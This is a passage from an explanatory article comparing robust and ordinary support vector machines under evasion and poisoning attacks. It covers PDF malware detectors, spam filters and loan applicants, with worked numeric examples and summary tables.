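No training method can make up for features that don't capture the attack. One of Tong and colleagues' attacks hid malicious code in parts of a file that the structural detectors don't examine, and it evaded even some of the best-trained versions. In the Android tests, enough changes made malicious apps almost identical to harmless ones in all the recorded features. Robust and ordinary SVMs fail equally in these cases, and the learner needs better features.

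### A wrong guess about the attacker's costs

An ordinary SVM also assumes something about transformation costs: that they are too high for anyone to change anything. It can therefore only underestimate the attacker, while a robust SVM can either underestimate or overestimate the attacker.

If the learner guesses ε = 0.5 in the two-feature example, the robust solution is (0.6, 0.2), and an attacker needs to change both features by 1.75 to reach the boundary. That is more than the 1.67 needed against the ordinary SVM but less than the 2 needed when the learner guesses 1. Any guess between 1 and 2 gives the same boundary as a guess of 1. At 2 or above, no w satisfies the constraints. A soft-margin SVM would still have a solution, but its weights shrink to zero if the guess is high enough, which is consistent with what happened to Zhou and colleagues' free-range machine on web spam.

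Guessing low is therefore often safer than guessing high against an attacker who only wants to do damage, at least while a low guess is still better than none. For loan applicants, neither direction is safe, because deserving people move too. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that errors about a feature's cost do the most harm when that cost is low, since the distance people can move is inversely proportional to the cost per unit. Suppose approval is worth 2 and the learner's guess is 0.1 too high. If a unit of change costs 1, people can move 2, but the learner's estimate is about 1.8. If it costs 0.1, people can move 20, but the learner's estimate is 10. With many features, these errors can add up until the classifier is little better than chance.

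One way to choose the settings is to measure accuracy under simulated attacks as well as on unaltered data. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* picks the weight limits that maximise

accuracy without an attack + λ × average accuracy over attacks of 1 to M changes.

The learner then no longer relies only on old data, which tend to favour assuming a weak attacker. It still has to choose M and λ, and the simulated attacks may differ from the real ones.

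### False alarms

Robustness is easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Tong and colleagues built a detector that flags every PDF containing JavaScript, and it withstood EvadeML. But it flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of the unaltered malicious ones, which makes it unusable for a provider that scans millions of attachments.

The robust SVMs showed a milder form of this problem. On unaltered files, Hidost trained on simulated changes performed almost as well overall as the original. But when the permitted false alarm rate was below 1%, it caught clearly fewer malicious files, so a user would have to let more malware through or block more harmless files. Holding the conserved features fixed reduced this loss for both SL2013 and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

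The 2011 spam study can't show whether the robust filters blocked more legitimate mail than ordinary ones. It reports F1, which combines missed spam with blocked legitimate mail, so a filter can score higher by catching more spam even if it also blocks more legitimate mail. The training model also assumes that honest senders adapt their mail a little, although Brückner and Scheffer note that few of them, except perhaps newsletter publishers, rewrite their mail to get past filters. Legitimate mail may therefore look slightly more like spam than the model predicts.

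An ordinary SVM doesn't make this mistake in training, but its owner may cause the same errors later by lowering the threshold when spam gets through. In lending, a stricter threshold also burdens deserving applicants, even when it classifies them correctly.

### Does robustness to evasion help against poisoning?

There appears to be no published comparison of how much poisoned training data harms an SVM built to resist evasion and an ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues left the question to future work in 2017. FLORAL withstands false labels better than an ordinary SVM in most tests, but its simulated attacker changes labels, not inputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an attacker who knows only the victim's type of classifier changes training labels to control the decision on one chosen case, such as the attacker's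 own loan application. But it covers linear classifiers in general, not those built to resist evasion.

A robust SVM with a Euclidean limit can't offer any protection against poisoning that tuning C in an ordinary SVM wouldn't, because tuning C can reproduce its boundary. A robust SVM also offers no extra protection when every message shifts equally and b is free, because it then has exactly the same w as the ordinary SVM, so the poison turns both boundaries by the same angle.

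With an ℓ∞ limit, the robust and ordinary SVMs can react differently, and either can be more vulnerable. In the earlier example with messages at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), an attacker might add one training example labelled as spam.

| Added example | Ordinary SVM | ℓ∞-robust SVM with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.2) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 4) | (0.4, 0.2) | (1, 1/3) |

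The example at (2, −1) turns the ordinary SVM's boundary by 27 degrees but doesn't move the robust SVM's. The robust SVM already ignored the second feature, so contradictory evidence about that feature has no effect. The example at (1, 4) moves only the robust SVM's boundary. The ordinary SVM gives this example a score of 1.2, which is outside the margin. The robust SVM assumes that an attacker could erase the example's first feature, so it has to put weight on the second.

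The robust SVM also gives an attacker more room to place examples that affect the boundary, because it ignores an example only when its score on the correct side exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖∗ instead of 1. A cap on the weights, however, would limit the attacker by preventing poisoned data from giving any one feature a very large weight. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

According to Xiao and colleagues, the usual defences against poisoning are removing outliers, combining several classifiers and using robust statistics. None of these requires a model of evasion. A provider that retrains on new mail therefore needs a separate defence for its training data, whichever SVM it uses.

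### Attack types and machines compared

In the table, "robust SVM" means one whose attacker model covers the attack in that row, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Robust SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually at least as accurate | Small loss if the assumed attack is mild; may give every example the same label if it is too strong |
| Small changes to every feature | Weak if many minor features share the weight | Stronger, but can become weaker against the next two attacks |
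| Change of limited Euclidean length | Already has the widest margin | Same boundary once the learner tunes C |
| Large changes to a few features | Weak if a few features carry most of the weight | Stronger with capped or evenly spread weights |
| Edits to real PDF files | Stopped 2–16% of attacks on three detectors and all of them on a fourth | Stopped 62–100%, or 87–100% with essential features fixed |
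| People who want approval | Approves undeserving people who can reach the threshold | Corrects for this if the learner knows the costs, but deserving people may have to pay more |
| Poisoned training inputs | One added image greatly increased the errors of an SVM trained on 100 images | No direct test of SVMs built to resist evasion |
| Flipped training labels | Weak when the attacker chooses the labels | FLORAL usually does better; no direct test of SVMs built to resist evasion |
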